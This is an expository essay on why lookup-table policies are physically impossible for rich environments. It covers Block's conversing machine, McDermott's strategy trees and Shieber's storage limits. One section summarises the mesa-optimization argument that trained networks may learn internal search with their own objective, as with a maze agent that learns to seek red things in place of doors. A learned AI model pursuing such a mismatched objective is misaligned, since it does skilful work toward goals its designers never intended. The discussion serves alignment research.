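# Lookup-table policies and the combinatorial explosion: what their impossibility rules out

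## What a lookup-table policy is and why its size matters

A lookup-table policy controls an agent with a stored list that holds one response for every situation the agent could meet. To act, the agent finds the entry for its current situation and carries out the response. Such lists work well for small problems, but each further step of interaction multiplies the number of possible situations, so a list that covers a long stretch of behaviour needs more entries than a physical device could hold. An agent that copes with a rich environment therefore cannot be using such a list. It is much less obvious that the agent must be working out the consequences of its actions before it acts.

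A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's next action from what it has observed so far. A *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. A *state* is a summary of the history that contains all that matters for what happens next. Even in a game as small as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), different histories can lead to the same state.

### One game, written three ways

Take the player who moves second, with noughts, and number the squares 1 to 9 from left to right and top to bottom. A *pure table* for this player has one separate entry per case and involves no computation beyond finding the entry. Some lines from a table that never loses could look like this:

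| Moves so far | Reply |
|---|---|
| X1 | O5 |
| X5 | O1 |
| X1, O5, X2 | O3 |
| X1, O5, X9 | O2 |
| X9, O5, X1 | O2 |

The last two lines describe the same board, reached by playing the moves in a different order. A *history table* has one entry per history, so it keeps both lines. A *state table* has one entry per state, so it merges them, because the order of past moves doesn't affect the rest of the game. Noughts can be on the move after at most 9 + 504 + 15,120 + 181,440 = 197,073 different sequences of moves, but on at most 2,781 different boards. (Both figures are upper bounds because they include lines of play that a win would have cut short.) Merging is easy here because the whole board is visible. In poker, where some cards are face down, the player would have to work out a state from the history, and a policy that does this does more than look up entries.

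The same player can also follow a short rule. If a line holds two noughts and a blank, the player fills the blank. Otherwise, if a line holds two crosses and a blank, the player fills that blank. If neither applies, the player takes the centre if it is free. A few more conditions follow for corners and double threats. This is a *compressed reactive policy*, which is much smaller than its table and computes the action directly from the input, without generating and comparing possible futures. The player checks the board's eight lines, but only in the current position.

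The remaining way is *search*: generating candidate actions or plans, predicting their results and comparing them to choose an action. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (fourth edition), describe an agent that, before acting, simulates sequences of actions in a model of the world until it finds one that reaches the goal. If there is an opponent, the simulation must also cover the opponent's replies. A finished board *s* has the value *V*(*s*) = +1 if noughts have won, 0 for a draw and −1 if crosses have won. For an unfinished board, *V*(*s*) is the largest value among the boards one move away if noughts are to play, and the smallest if crosses are. The program tries every empty square, computes *V* for each resulting board and plays the move with the highest value.

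That program is about as short as the rule, but it does far more work per move. At the first reply, eight squares are empty, and the players could fill them in up to 8! = 40,320 orders. However, the program needs only the rules of the game and a definition of winning, and contains nothing about centres, corners or double threats.

Running the search once on each of the 2,781 boards and recording its answers produces a state table that makes exactly the same moves as the search. An opponent who sees only the moves cannot tell whether the search or the table chose them, though the time per move might reveal it.

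### From a prepared reply to the table-driven agent

The idea of a table that behaves like a thinking thing predates the learned systems to which people now apply it. It began as an objection to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces the objection to a passing remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956 that a machine could in principle hold a prepared reply to every input. McCarthy and Claude Shannon concluded that a definition of thinking would have to involve how a machine arrives at its responses. In 1981 the philosopher Block developed the idea into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He used an imaginary conversing machine of this kind to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent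 depends on the processing behind it.

The table in this debate is a history table, since the key to each reply is the conversation so far. McDermott points out that the key can omit the machine's own past replies, because the judge's messages already determine them. Omitting the machine's own moves in noughts and crosses leaves at most 9 + 63 + 315 + 945 = 1,332 of the 197,073 entries. The size of the table for a task therefore depends on what counts as a separate entry.

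Block needed his machine only as a possibility, but for people who build agents the table was a candidate design, if a bad one. Russell and Norvig (1995) treat it that way in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the first edition of their textbook. Their table-driven agent adds each new observation to a stored sequence, looks up the whole sequence in a table, and returns the action listed there. They grant that this does what a designer wants, since it produces the right action every time, but they consider it hopeless. The table would be enormous even for chess, and the designer would need far too long to build it. An agent with a learning mechanism would take forever to learn the entries. They also raise an objection unrelated to size, which is that the agent would be lost if its environment changed unexpectedly, because the designer fixed every action beforehand.

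That complaint matters most in an *open-ended environment*, one that, unlike noughts and crosses, keeps producing situations nobody could have listed in advance. Russell and Norvig give the example of a program that scans online news sources for stories its customers would like and has to change its plans when a connection fails or a new source appears.

The book's alternative to the table is a small program that produces the same behaviour. The *Intelligent Agents* chapter of the third edition illustrates this with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The vacuum observes which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, which makes four possible observations and 4^*T* possible sequences of *T* observations. Ignoring the past leaves only four cases, which a three-line rule covers: if the square is dirty, suck; if not, move to the other square. In another example, engineers once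 carried long printed tables of square roots, which a calculator now replaces with five lines of Newton's method. The method starts from a guess and corrects it until its square is close enough to the input.

Neither program compares possible futures. Newton's method is perhaps a borderline case because it works towards a target by repeated trial, but it computes each guess from the last and never weighs one candidate against another. The programs that *Intelligent Agents* puts in place of the table include "reflex" agents, which follow condition-action rules such as braking when the car in front brakes, and agents that choose actions based on a goal or a measure of utility. Yet the 1995 chapter sums up its case against the table by contrasting it with an agent that "reasons", as if those were the only two options. Much of the later argument about learned systems depends on the same contrast.

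### Why training might favour search

To train a neural network, engineers choose a measure of success and a procedure that adjusts the network's parameters until it scores well. They don't write the policy themselves, and their choices don't determine whether it will resemble the table, the rule or the search.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't qualify because the search was done by the person who designed it. Hubinger later conceded on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously hard to define, but he kept this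 mechanistic definition. Training is itself an optimizer in this sense, because it searches over parameters. If the trained network also searches, the 2019 paper calls it a *mesa-optimizer*.

Hubinger and colleagues care whether a policy searches because a policy that does has its own objective, which may differ from the one used in training. Suppose engineers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training scores would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. If competence in rich environments required search, every highly capable system would carry this risk. However, Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives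 that worry them.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that the pressure to compress a policy favours policies that search. Some tasks require a very complex policy, and because training tends to favour simpler models, it will, other things being equal, favour a highly compressed version of that policy. One way to compress a policy is to exploit the general structure of the task instead of memorizing the right output for each input. A policy that searches does this, since it needs only a method for finding good behaviour, not the details of that behaviour. It can also pick up the important features of its surroundings while it runs, so it needs less built-in knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest where details vary widely but the high-level structure stays the same, as in chess and Go, where tree search guided by heuristics works from any position. Search would not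 help a classifier trained on random noise, because noise has no structure to exploit.

How far a preference for simple policies favours search depends on how simplicity is measured. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on the length of a policy's description to favour search, and a penalty on its running time to disfavour it, because a model with little time to run does better with answers worked out beforehand. They also offer a conjecture, which they label speculative, that for a given problem neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates will be one that searches. This is compatible with compression favouring search, because a policy can be tiny as source code and huge as a circuit. A program states a loop once however many times it runs, while a circuit needs new gates for every pass. A trained network has a fixed number of layers and does a bounded amount of work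 at each step, so in this respect it is at least somewhat like a circuit.

A separate argument in the same paper concerns variety. Suppose an environment has *N* instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Training has a total amount *P* of optimization to spend. It costs *f*(*x*) to produce a model that can do an amount *x* of optimization for itself at run time, and training spreads whatever is left evenly over the instances. Each instance then receives

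$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,$$

and training should settle on the *x* that makes this largest. A little more run-time search pays for itself as long as its marginal cost *f*′(*x*) is below *N*. So the more varied the environment, the stronger the pull towards search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The one that matters here is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy, which leaves no room for a rule that many instances share. Outside search, the model allows only tuning for one instance at a time, and that is close to filling in a table.

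The paper expected many models of the time, which took far more computation to train than to run, to be networks of well-tuned heuristics with no search inside. It makes an exception for games like chess, and suggests that a network trained to play chess well from the board alone would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Researchers have since been able to check this guess against real chess networks.

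### Three claims that are easy to run together

The argument is that a lookup table for a rich environment is impossible, so any policy that does well there must be compressed. Search is one compact form a policy can take, so by this reasoning, training that favours compact policies favours search.

Search is one compact form a policy can take, but that does not show that training favours it. The short rule for noughts and crosses is also compact, and Hubinger and colleagues cite that game as one where simple rules give perfect play and training need not produce search. To show that compression favours search, one has to show that in the environments of interest search is shorter than any reactive policy that performs as well, by whatever measure of length training actually penalizes. The size of the lookup table does not settle this, because search and compact reactive policies are both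 far smaller than the table.

This chain of reasoning tends to combine three separate claims. The weakest is that no pure table can exist for a rich environment, which can be checked by counting the entries and comparing the total with what physics allows. A much stronger claim is that no policy without search can do well there. This covers every possible reactive policy, including ones nobody has thought of, so showing that one reactive design fails would not establish it. The third claim is that training will produce search, which depends on what training procedures find and favor, as well as on what policies exist.

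The claim about training could be true even if the other two were false. Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that must output a path through a single long maze. A machine could easily store the finite list of turns. But a general maze-solving program is shorter than the list, so a training procedure that penalized description length heavily enough might still arrive at the program, and the network could then solve mazes it had never seen.

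## Counting the entries a table would need

To test the claim that no pure table can exist for a rich environment, we can start by counting the entries it would need. Block's imagined conversing machine is a convenient first case because he described how it works in enough detail for readers to calculate how much it must store.

### Block's machine

Block begins with *typable strings*, all the series of sentences a person could type within an hour. A keyboard has a limited number of keys and a typist has a top speed, so the number of these strings is enormous but finite. A team of programmers picks out the *sensible strings*, those that read as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense throughout. The machine will play that party. What makes sense depends on the conversation, so a nonsensical reply is fine if the judge asks for nonsense. Block suggests that the programmers could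 make the replies convincing by giving the answers one particular person would give, such as his Aunt Bertha.

The machine holds the sensible strings on tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, chooses one at random and types that string's fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up.

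In another version, the programmers write a single reply to each sentence the judge could open with, then a single reply to each thing the judge could type next, and so on. McDermott calls this a *strategy tree*. Each possible input is a branch, and a conversation is a path from top to bottom. Thousands of strings on the tape may share an opening, but the tree stores that opening only once. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, adds that the branching thins out towards the bottom, because each message uses up part of the hour and leaves time for fewer continuations. The judge could type gibberish, so the tree needs branches for that too. If the judge types a row of alternating x's and y's, the aunt might reply that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

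Block estimates the size of the list when he answers the objection that such a machine is impossible. He uses the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes "utterly arbitrarily" that 10^15 of them are also meaningful. An hour's test might need 100 such sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings. This estimate is too high in that most strings of meaningful sentences don't form a sensible conversation, but too low in that it leaves out everything meaningless that a judge could type.

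### The general count

Suppose an agent can receive any of *b* different observations at each step. There are *b* possible first observations, *b*^2 possible sequences of two, and *b*^*T* possible sequences of length *T*. The agent has to act at every step, so its table needs entries for the shorter sequences as well. *Intelligent Agents* gives the total as

$$b+b^2+\dots+b^T=\frac{b\,(b^T-1)}{b-1}.$$

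The last term makes up most of this sum, so *b*^*T* alone is a good enough estimate. For the vacuum cleaner with four possible observations, a table for ten steps has 1,398,100 entries, of which 4^10 = 1,048,576 belong to the tenth step. The number of digits in *b*^*T* grows in proportion to *T*, so doubling the time an agent runs roughly squares the number of entries.

The count assumes that *b* is finite, which is obvious for typed messages but less so for sight or touch. Block argues that an intelligent being could have senses of limited precision. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and pass on each picture as a grid of black and white dots. A grid of *n* dots allows 2^*n* pictures, a finite number that grows quickly with *n*. *Intelligent Agents* does a similar calculation for an automated taxi with one camera, which delivers about 27 megabytes per second. For an hour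 of driving, the number of table entries would have more than 230 billion digits.

The value of *b* also depends on what the designer treats as an observation. McDermott considers a judge who types the same sentence twice, once slowly and once quickly, then asks the machine which was which. To answer, the machine would need separate branches for every possible timing of every message. McDermott avoids this by assuming that each message reaches the machine all at once.

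If the key includes the agent's own actions, of which *a* are possible at each step, each step multiplies the number of histories by *ab*. *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this larger count, (*ab*)^*T*. A deterministic policy, which always does the same thing after the same observations, can leave its own actions out of the key, as in McDermott's simplification. Block's tape machine can't, because it chooses among matching strings at random and later has to check which one it chose. But McDermott points out that a designer can make the random choices while building the program, which produces a deterministic table that a judge who talks to it only once can't tell from one that chooses at random.

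Block's figure has to be recalculated for the tree. Only the judge's sentences create branches, and they make up about 50 of the 100 in the test, so the tree has about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 entries. That is the square root of Block's number, but each further exchange still multiplies the number of entries by 10^15. The figure also depends on the guess that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences. If the judge may type any of Miller's 10^30 grammatical sentences, 50 turns again give 10^1500 entries.

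McDermott's own estimate is much larger because he gives the judge more freedom. There are about 7 × 10^988 possible 500-character messages using 94 visible characters and the space. Most of these are gibberish, so he limits the judge to 85 words, nearly all from a list of the 10,000 most common words, with a small allowance for invented words and punctuation. That still leaves about 10^367 possible messages per turn. He gives the total for 50 exchanges as about 10^17,500. The correct figure is (10^367)^50, or 10^18,350, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

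A table with room for *M* entries can cover about log *M* / log *b* exchanges, so even a large increase in storage adds few exchanges. With 10^15 possible messages per turn, a table of 10^30 entries would cover two exchanges, and one of 10^60 entries would cover four.

### Merging histories that lead to the same state

Merging histories that lead to the same state can save the most entries. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. The robot can be in five places, and the laboratory can have five degrees of tidiness. Four other features are either true or false: mail is waiting, the robot has the mail, the user wants coffee, and the robot has the coffee. That makes 5 × 5 × 2^4 = 400 states.

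If the robot can observe all six features, a history table for ten steps could need up to 400^10, or about 10^26, entries. A state table needs 400, and it needs no more if the robot works for a year. (If the job ends at a fixed time, the best action may depend on how many steps remain, which raises the number to at most 400 × *T*.) This works because of what Boutilier and colleagues call the Markov assumption, that once the present state is known, earlier states don't help to predict the next one:

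$$\Pr(S^{t+1}\mid S^t,S^{t-1},\dots,S^0)=\Pr(S^{t+1}\mid S^t).$$

Here *S*^*t* is the state at step *t*. With a small, fixed set of states, merging removes *T* from the exponent altogether.

Boutilier and colleagues note that if the next state depends on the last *k* states, one can treat those *k* states as one larger state. With *N* original states, the table then has up to *N*^*k* entries. That number doesn't grow with *T*, but it grows exponentially with *k*. If something from the beginning can still matter at the end, *k* has to grow with *T*, and merging may save very little.

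In one of McDermott's example conversations, the judge gives the name Pradeep and warns that a question about it will come later. The judge could have given any of a huge number of other names, and the tree needs a separate copy of everything that follows each one, identical except for the name. If the judge states ten such facts and each could take a thousand values, the machine has to distinguish 10^30 cases. With a storage location for the name, one copy would be enough. McDermott doesn't allow this in a table program, and it does go beyond pure lookup, because the machine would then build its reply by inserting the stored name.

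Each extra true-or-false feature doubles the number of states, so an office robot that also had to track whether each of a hundred doors was open would have 400 × 2^100, or about 5 × 10^32, states. Merging then removes *T* from the exponent but leaves the number of features there. Some features may not affect what the robot should do, and a designer who knows which ones can leave them out. Boutilier and colleagues say that analysts in operations research often do this by hand, but that AI planners usually can't rely on users having the expertise to do it.

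Merging runs into a further problem when the agent can't see the state. The office robot can check for mail only in the mail room, and even there its sensors sometimes miss it. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) discusses such agents. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of an agent that has to infer the state from imperfect observations. The agent can replace its history with a *belief*, which gives the probability of each possible state. The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to choosing an action, and the agent can update it using only its latest action and observation. But probabilities vary continuously, so even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs.

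How many entries the belief saves depends on the environment. Suppose the robot's sensor reports "mail" or "no mail", is right 90% of the time in either case, and the mail never moves. The belief then depends only on how many reports of each kind there have been, so the 2^*T* possible sequences of *T* reports lead to only *T* + 1 beliefs. If mail can arrive or disappear between reports, recent reports count for more than old ones, so the order matters, and in general each of the 2^*T* sequences can lead to a different belief.

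For a fixed number of steps, a finite set of regions with one action per region covers all the beliefs, a result that Pineau and colleagues credit to Sondik. An agent that uses these regions still has to do more than look up an entry, because it must calculate its belief and find the region that contains it. Pineau and colleagues also note that the numbers of states and histories often make planning hard independently of each other. Planning can become exponentially harder with more steps even when there are few states, and a problem with many states may have few histories that matter.

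### Leaving out what won't happen

An agent's own choices prevent many situations from arising. Leaving those situations out of a history table reduces the number of entries from (*ab*)^*T* to *b*^*T*, the same reduction as dropping the agent's actions from the key. Block's figure already includes this reduction, which took it from 10^1500 to 10^750, so it can't be applied again.

A state table can also be made smaller by leaving out positions that the player's own choices prevent. In noughts and crosses, 252 boards have two crosses and one nought. A player who always answers the first cross in the centre, or in square 1 if the centre is taken, will meet only 35 of them. The smaller table may have no entry for a game in which somebody else made the first reply differently. It must still cover the branches that the opponent or the environment creates.

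A designer could go further and store only the histories that are likely to occur. Information theory gives a rough count of these using the *entropy rate h*, the average number of bits of new information per step. Suppose a sensor gives a common reading nine times in ten and a rare one otherwise, with each reading independent of the others. Over 1,000 steps, a typical sequence contains about 900 common readings and 100 rare ones, and its probability is about

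$$0.9^{900}\times 0.1^{100}\approx 2^{-469}.$$

Of the 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible sequences, about 2^469, or 10^141, are typical, and together these account for nearly all the probability. In general, there are about 2^(*hT*) typical sequences of length *T*, where *h* is the entropy per step, here about 0.47 bits. This formula describes how the exponent grows over long sequences. At any particular length, a table that covers nearly every run needs a somewhat larger exponent, because runs vary.

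The entropy rate *h* can't exceed log₂ *b*, and equals it only when every sequence is equally likely in the long run. Predictable surroundings therefore shrink the table, but the number of entries still grows exponentially with *T* unless *h* is zero. Suppose the judge's next remark in Block's test were only as hard to predict as a choice among a million equally likely sentences. Fifty turns would still give about (10^6)^50 = 10^300 likely conversations, and the store of 10^30 entries would cover five exchanges instead of two.

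Unlike merging, storing only likely histories leaves the table with no answer when something unlikely happens, and an opponent or judge who understands the table can make unlikely things happen on purpose. Such a table would not meet Block's definition of conversational intelligence, which requires sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

Another way to shrink the table is to keep every entry but make each one shorter. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates the least space this could take for a program tested on 100 inputs, each a billion bits long, with outputs of the same length. Written out in full, the table takes 200 billion bits. If all 200 strings are different, the shortest possible codes for them average log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, which reduces the table to roughly 1,530 bits. This leaves out the space needed for the program that converts between codes and strings. The coded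 table still grows with the number of entries, so this doesn't help with 10^750 of them.

One commenter on the post objected that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. The reply was that it still matters how a program produces its outputs, because two programs that have matched so far may differ on new inputs. Another commenter found the line between tables and direct calculation somewhat arbitrary. The reply was that a lookup table, even a coded one, has an identifiable row for each input. By that standard, a program that reduces many inputs to a few cases before looking up the case is not purely a table, and neither is a policy that must work out the state from its history before using a state table.

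### Block's ways of shrinking the machine

Block's argument required only that the machine be logically possible, but he also suggested several ways to make it smaller. One is to hold the test in Basic English, which has 850 words. He gives no revised figure, but we can estimate the saving from McDermott's count. If we ignore invented words and punctuation, a 10,000-word vocabulary allows 10^340 messages of 85 words, and an 850-word vocabulary allows about 10^249. The smaller vocabulary would also limit what the judge may type.

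Another suggestion is that if a machine only has to match people, it can converse as imperfectly as they do, misreading things, getting bored and rambling on without listening. McDermott points out that this lets different parts of the tree share their continuations, because the machine in effect forgets how the conversation reached that point. This again merges histories, but now they differ in ways that a more attentive speaker would respond to.

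Block then proposes a hybrid, with a few trees and a "bag of tricks" like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitates a psychiatrist. ELIZA looks for key words in a fixed order of priority, swaps "I" and "you", and falls back on stock replies when it finds none. One version is only 200 lines of code. In a contest in Boston in 1991, five of the ten judges mistook a variant of it for a person, though most of them knew little about computers. The variant was easy to trip up, and one judge who ended a sentence with "aren't you?" got a garbled reply.

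In the hybrid, rules replace many of the stored entries, so it is partly a compressed reactive policy. McDermott objects that nobody has offered a plausible short list of tricks that would make the tree much smaller and still let the program pass the test. He adds that if "tricks" could mean programming techniques in general, almost any successful program would count as a table plus some tricks. He therefore insists that a table program contain the whole tree.

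Block also considers a test with no time limit. Suppose human memory can hold no more than 200 years of conversation. The programmers could then join the ends of their strings into loops of, say, a thousand years, and a person talking to the machine would never notice the repetition. The table would stop growing with the length of the test, but it would have to cover a thousand years of conversation. At 50 exchanges an hour without a break, and with 10^15 possible messages each time, the number of entries would have more than six billion digits. The programmers could instead keep extending the strings during the test and discard the branches the conversation didn't take. The machine would then no longer have a fixed program, and the programmers would have to keep writing replies until the judge stopped typing.

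Block concedes that all such savings "merely postpone" the explosion. In his first paper, he still hopes they might postpone it long enough to simulate human conversation. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, he describes the full machine as logically but not physically possible.

The distinction between postponing the explosion and avoiding it also matters for search, which can need exponentially more computation as it goes further ahead. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, held that the task of intelligence is to keep this growth in check. Block considers adding such a condition to the definition of intelligence. He replies that some version of his machine may qualify if postponing the explosion is enough, while requiring a thinker to avoid it altogether might exclude people, because human thought may also only postpone it.

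## Physical limits on storing the table

On Block's guesses, a table for an hour of typed conversation needs about 10^750 entries, far more than any memory could hold. A table for a short enough conversation would fit. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber fixed the size of the memory and calculated how long a *memorizing machine*, his name for a machine like Block's, could keep a conversation going.

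### The longest conversation a store can support

Suppose the judge's remarks bring in *β* bits of new information per second. By the entropy count, there are then about 2^(*βt*) likely conversations lasting *t* seconds, and the machine needs a stored reply for each. Even if every reply took up a single bit, a store of *M* bits would be full once 2^(*βt*) reached *M*. The longest conversation it can support is therefore

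$$t=\frac{\log_2 M}{\beta}.$$

To calculate *β*, Shieber assumes English speech at 200 words a minute, with five characters per word and one bit of information per character. This gives 1,000 bits a minute, or 16.7 bits per second.

For *M*, Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, began with a store as large as the universe and as finely divided as he could justify. He allowed one bit per cube with sides of about 10^−35 metres, the Planck length. Quantum theory predicts that space itself fluctuates strongly at that scale, and storing anything on a smaller scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. He counted only the part of the universe that could have affected a given place by now, which fits inside a sphere as wide as the distance light has travelled since the universe began. This store would hold about 10^184 bits, which he rounded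 up to 10^200. He found that about 140 words, less than a minute of talk, would exhaust even the larger figure.

He redid the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), using a sphere with a radius of 6.9 billion light years and no rounding up. The answer was 36.6 seconds. (His worksheet has a slip in converting metres to Planck lengths, and correcting it takes off about a quarter of a second.)

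Making the store bigger adds little conversation time. A sphere with ten times the radius has a thousand times the volume, but log₂ 1,000 is only about 10, so the larger table covers only about 10 more bits of conversation. At 16.7 bits per second, that adds 0.6 seconds, for a total of 37.2. A sphere one mile in radius, still at one bit per Planck volume, supports 23.1 seconds, which is less than 14 seconds short of what a store the size of the universe supports.

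A machine billions of light years across also couldn't fetch its replies in time. During a test of *t* seconds, a signal can travel at most *t* light seconds, so anything stored farther away is useless. Shieber therefore repeated the calculation, each time using the previous limit, in light seconds, as the radius of the store. A store 36.5 light seconds in radius supports a conversation of 27.2 seconds, a store 27.2 light seconds in radius supports 27.1, and further rounds change almost nothing. This limit allows a signal to travel the radius only once in the whole conversation. If the machine must send a hundred signals to the edge of the store and back, the limit falls to 25.7 seconds.

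The signal argument also makes the size and age of the universe irrelevant. Even in an infinite universe, a machine answering within half a minute could use only the part within half a light minute.

No engineer could make anything resembling these stores. At one terabit per cubic centimetre, which Shieber calls only "slightly more reasonable", the sphere with a one-mile radius supports 5.6 seconds. The table below gives his results and the number of bits and words each represents. An explanation of the rows based on surface area follows.

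| Store | Bits of conversation | Words | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe, one bit per Planck volume | 610 | 122 | 36.6 |
| The same with ten times the radius | 620 | 124 | 37.2 |
| One bit per Planck volume, within reach of a signal | 452 | 90 | 27.1 |
| Universe, one bit per Planck area of surface | 409 | 82 | 24.5 |
| One bit per Planck area, within reach of a signal | 302 | 60 | 18.1 |
| One mile in radius, one bit per Planck volume | 385 | 77 | 23.1 |
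| One mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 94 | 19 | 5.6 |

### Why surface area sets the limit

A store with one bit in every Planck volume could not exist, because the energy needed to hold that much information would make it collapse. Physicists have a tighter limit that takes this into account. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed that the entropy *S* of anything that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* and has total energy *E* (including the energy of its mass) satisfies

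$$S\le\frac{2\pi kRE}{\hbar c},$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. Entropy here measures how many different states the object could be in, and hence how much information it could hold. So storing more takes either more room or more energy.

It might seem that a small store could hold any amount if we kept adding energy. But a sphere of radius *R* becomes a black hole when its energy reaches *Rc*⁴/2*G*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. Putting that maximum into Bekenstein's formula gives

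$$\frac{S}{k}\le\frac{\pi R^2c^3}{\hbar G}=\frac{A}{4\ell_P^2},$$

where *A* = 4π*R*² is the sphere's surface area and *ℓ*_P is the Planck length. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. The capacity of the best possible store therefore grows with its surface, not its volume. The *holographic principle* extends this to regions of space in general, roughly as if everything inside a region could be written on its boundary.

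For Shieber's sphere of 6.9 billion light years, the formula gives about 7 × 10^121 bits. The region astronomers can observe today is larger, with a radius of about 46 billion light years, because space expanded while the light was travelling. For that region, the formula gives about 3 × 10^123 bits. In his first paper, Shieber uses the round figure of 10^120 and reports that the physicist Seth Lloyd reached the same figure in 2002 by counting the distinct quantum states available to the universe. Lloyd's count drops to 10^90 if it leaves out information stored in gravity.

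These estimates differ by factors of thousands or, in the last case, by a factor of 10^30, but they make little difference to the length of the conversation. A store of 10^90 bits covers 18 seconds, and one of 3 × 10^123 bits covers just under 25. Shieber's surface calculation allows slightly more storage than Bekenstein's formula because it assumes a full bit per Planck area. It gives 24.5 seconds for the universe, or about 18 if signals have to travel across the store.

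### A camera with a hundred pixels

A lookup table grows faster with visual input than with speech. Suppose a robot's only sense is a camera with a grid of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible frames. There are about 10^60 sequences of two frames and 2 × 10^90 of three, which exceeds Lloyd's lower figure. Four frames give 2.6 × 10^120 sequences, just over Shieber's round number, and five give 3 × 10^150, far more than the 3 × 10^123 bits that the surface limit allows for the observable universe. At 25 frames per second, a history table for this robot would exceed that limit within a fifth of a second.

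A robot that needed only its current frame of 100 binary pixels could use a state table with 2^100 entries. At one bit per entry and a terabit per cubic centimetre, the table would fill a cube nearly 11 kilometres on each side. Such a table is physically possible but beyond what engineers could build, even though merging histories has completely removed time from the exponent.

This count treats every frame as equally likely, but real frames are far from that. Almost all of the 2^100 pictures look like television static, which a camera pointed at a room would never produce. McDermott makes a similar point about a robot with a full set of human senses. In a table covering every mathematically possible sequence of inputs, nearly all of the entries would describe a universe of white noise. To include only the physically possible sequences, the designer would need to know what is physically possible,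 which could depend on a jet passing overhead or on how somebody returns a ping-pong ball.

The table grows more slowly when frames are more predictable, and the entropy rate accounts for this. If each frame added only 10 bits of new information instead of 100, a store of 10^122 bits would be full after 40 frames, or 1.6 seconds. At one bit per frame, it would be full after about 405 frames, or 16 seconds. A camera facing a blank wall receives no new information, so its table would not grow. A robot that moves among people and objects is unlikely to receive less than one bit per frame, though a 100-pixel camera in a quiet room might come close to that.

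### How much depends on the assumptions

Shieber's formula has the same property for speech. The length of the conversation depends only on the logarithm of storage but is inversely proportional to the entropy rate, so halving the rate doubles the length. If the calculation has a weak point, it is probably the entropy rate.

One bit per character is a low estimate for English, chosen to favour the machine. Shieber cites a published upper bound of 1.75 bits, which would reduce the 36.6 seconds to 21. The largest store in the table above would last an hour at the same speaking rate only if the entropy were about 0.01 bits per character. The judge's 12,000 or so words in that hour would then carry no more information than 120 words of ordinary speech.

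These times assume a pace of 200 words a minute, but the original test uses typed messages, and only the judge's half of the conversation creates branches. If the judge types 40 words a minute for half of the time, new information arrives ten times more slowly. The best physically possible table then lasts about three minutes instead of 18 seconds, and the mile-wide sphere at a terabit per cubic centimetre lasts nearly one minute instead of 5.6 seconds. Turing's own prediction about the test, which Shieber quotes, concerned five minutes of questioning. A store with one bit in every Planck volume of the universe would last about six minutes at this slower pace, but it would have collapsed, and most of it would be too far away to supply an answer. At any pace, the judge can use about 60 words before the best physically possible table runs out.

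Only a very large error in the physics would change this. Shieber considers the possibility that his estimate of the universe's capacity is too low by a factor of 10^1000. The critical length would then be about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

Another assumption is that the table must cover all the likely conversations. This is stricter than necessary, since people sometimes give senseless answers too. Shieber suggests that a machine able to handle half of all possible conversations has a general ability to converse. But covering only half of them would let a table of the same size handle conversations just one bit longer, or 0.06 seconds of speech. Covering one conversation in a million would add only 20 bits, or 1.2 seconds. For an hour of speech at Shieber's rate, a store of 10^122 bits could cover only about one conversation in 10^17,940.

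A judge who sees only a few conversations can still estimate what fraction of all possible conversations a machine can handle, provided the few are drawn at random. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the red area is very unlikely to be less than half of the board. Similarly, suppose judges hold *n* conversations drawn at random from all the possible ones, and the machine does well in more than three quarters of them. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of such a result would be below *e*^(−*n*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

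The guarantee depends on the judge choosing questions freely. A table that stores one conversation can reproduce it perfectly, and its size grows only in proportion to the conversation's length. Someone who only reads the transcript can't tell whether the judge kept to questions the programmers had prepared for. Shieber notes that for this reason a successful test convinces the judge but need not convince anyone else. The physical argument therefore applies to an agent that can cope with whatever situations arise, and a record of good behaviour is evidence of that ability only if the situations in the record weren't known in advance.

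### What infeasibility proves

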